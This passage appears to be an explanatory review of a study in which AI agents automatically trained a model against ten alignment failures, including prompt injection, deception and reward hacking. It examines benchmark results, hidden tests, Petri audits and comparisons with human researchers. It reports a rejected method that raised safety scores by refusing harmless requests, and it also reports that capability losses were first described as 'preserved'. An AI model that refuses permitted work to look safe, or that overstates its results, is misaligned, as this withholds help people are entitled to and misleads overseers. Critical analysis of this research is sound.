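A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, which would make it useless. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6% on a version of the headroom measure adapted to ten behaviours. Another scored 48.0%, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused harmless requests more often than before. Every method that scored between these two failed the same check.

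The rejected method shows that much more of the headroom is attainable if extra refusals are acceptable, but it is unknown how much is attainable without them. A week of search ended at 21.6%, which Chen and colleagues rightly do not call a limit.

In the main experiment, the agents' methods also had to pass tests of general knowledge, maths and instruction following, but these tests could miss a decline of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The method that closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking lost 10 points on maths. The first version of the paper describes capability as preserved, while the later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), more accurately says "largely" preserved.

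### Benchmarks the agents never saw

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. The improvements also held when they retrained larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, with methods chosen partly by their scores on the hidden benchmarks.

A single hidden benchmark can be misleading, though. In a side experiment, agents optimized for only one prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of its headroom. The winning method also closed 69.4% on the benchmark that had been the hidden test in the main experiment, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Anyone who checked only the hidden test from the main experiment would have concluded that the method worked in general.

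The most independent test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour and another rates the worst response from 1 to 10, where 1 is the safest. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every behaviour. For two of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues give enough detail to compare the results with the benchmarks:

- On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. That is 86% of the distance to a perfect 1, similar to the 79% on the benchmarks.
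- On deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the distance, although the same method had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks.

On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings did as well in the audit as the winner, so moving from the middle to the top of the rankings brought no measurable benefit there. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be unable to guide further improvement, or that the small model may already be about as safe as it can become. A skyline for the audit would help decide between these explanations.

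Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine which methods work. But people still have to judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment research can only target stand-ins for alignment, and that a mistaken judgement about what those stand-ins imply can go undetected. The deception result is a mild example of such a mistake, which was caught because a second test was available.

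### People and a released model as reference points

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports in its summary that on deception the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average and the human ideas closed 20%. The first figure averages only the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. The agents could also learn from the scores of about 150 attempts, whereas the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

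In the last experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Sonnet 5 therefore achieved 90% of the released version's improvement, which makes the remaining 35% of the gap look much less like a failure of its method.

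The released model isn't an upper bound either. The agent optimized directly for this audit of ten behaviours, while Anthropic's training has to cover many others. An agent could therefore score higher than the released model on the audit and still produce a model that is less aligned overall.
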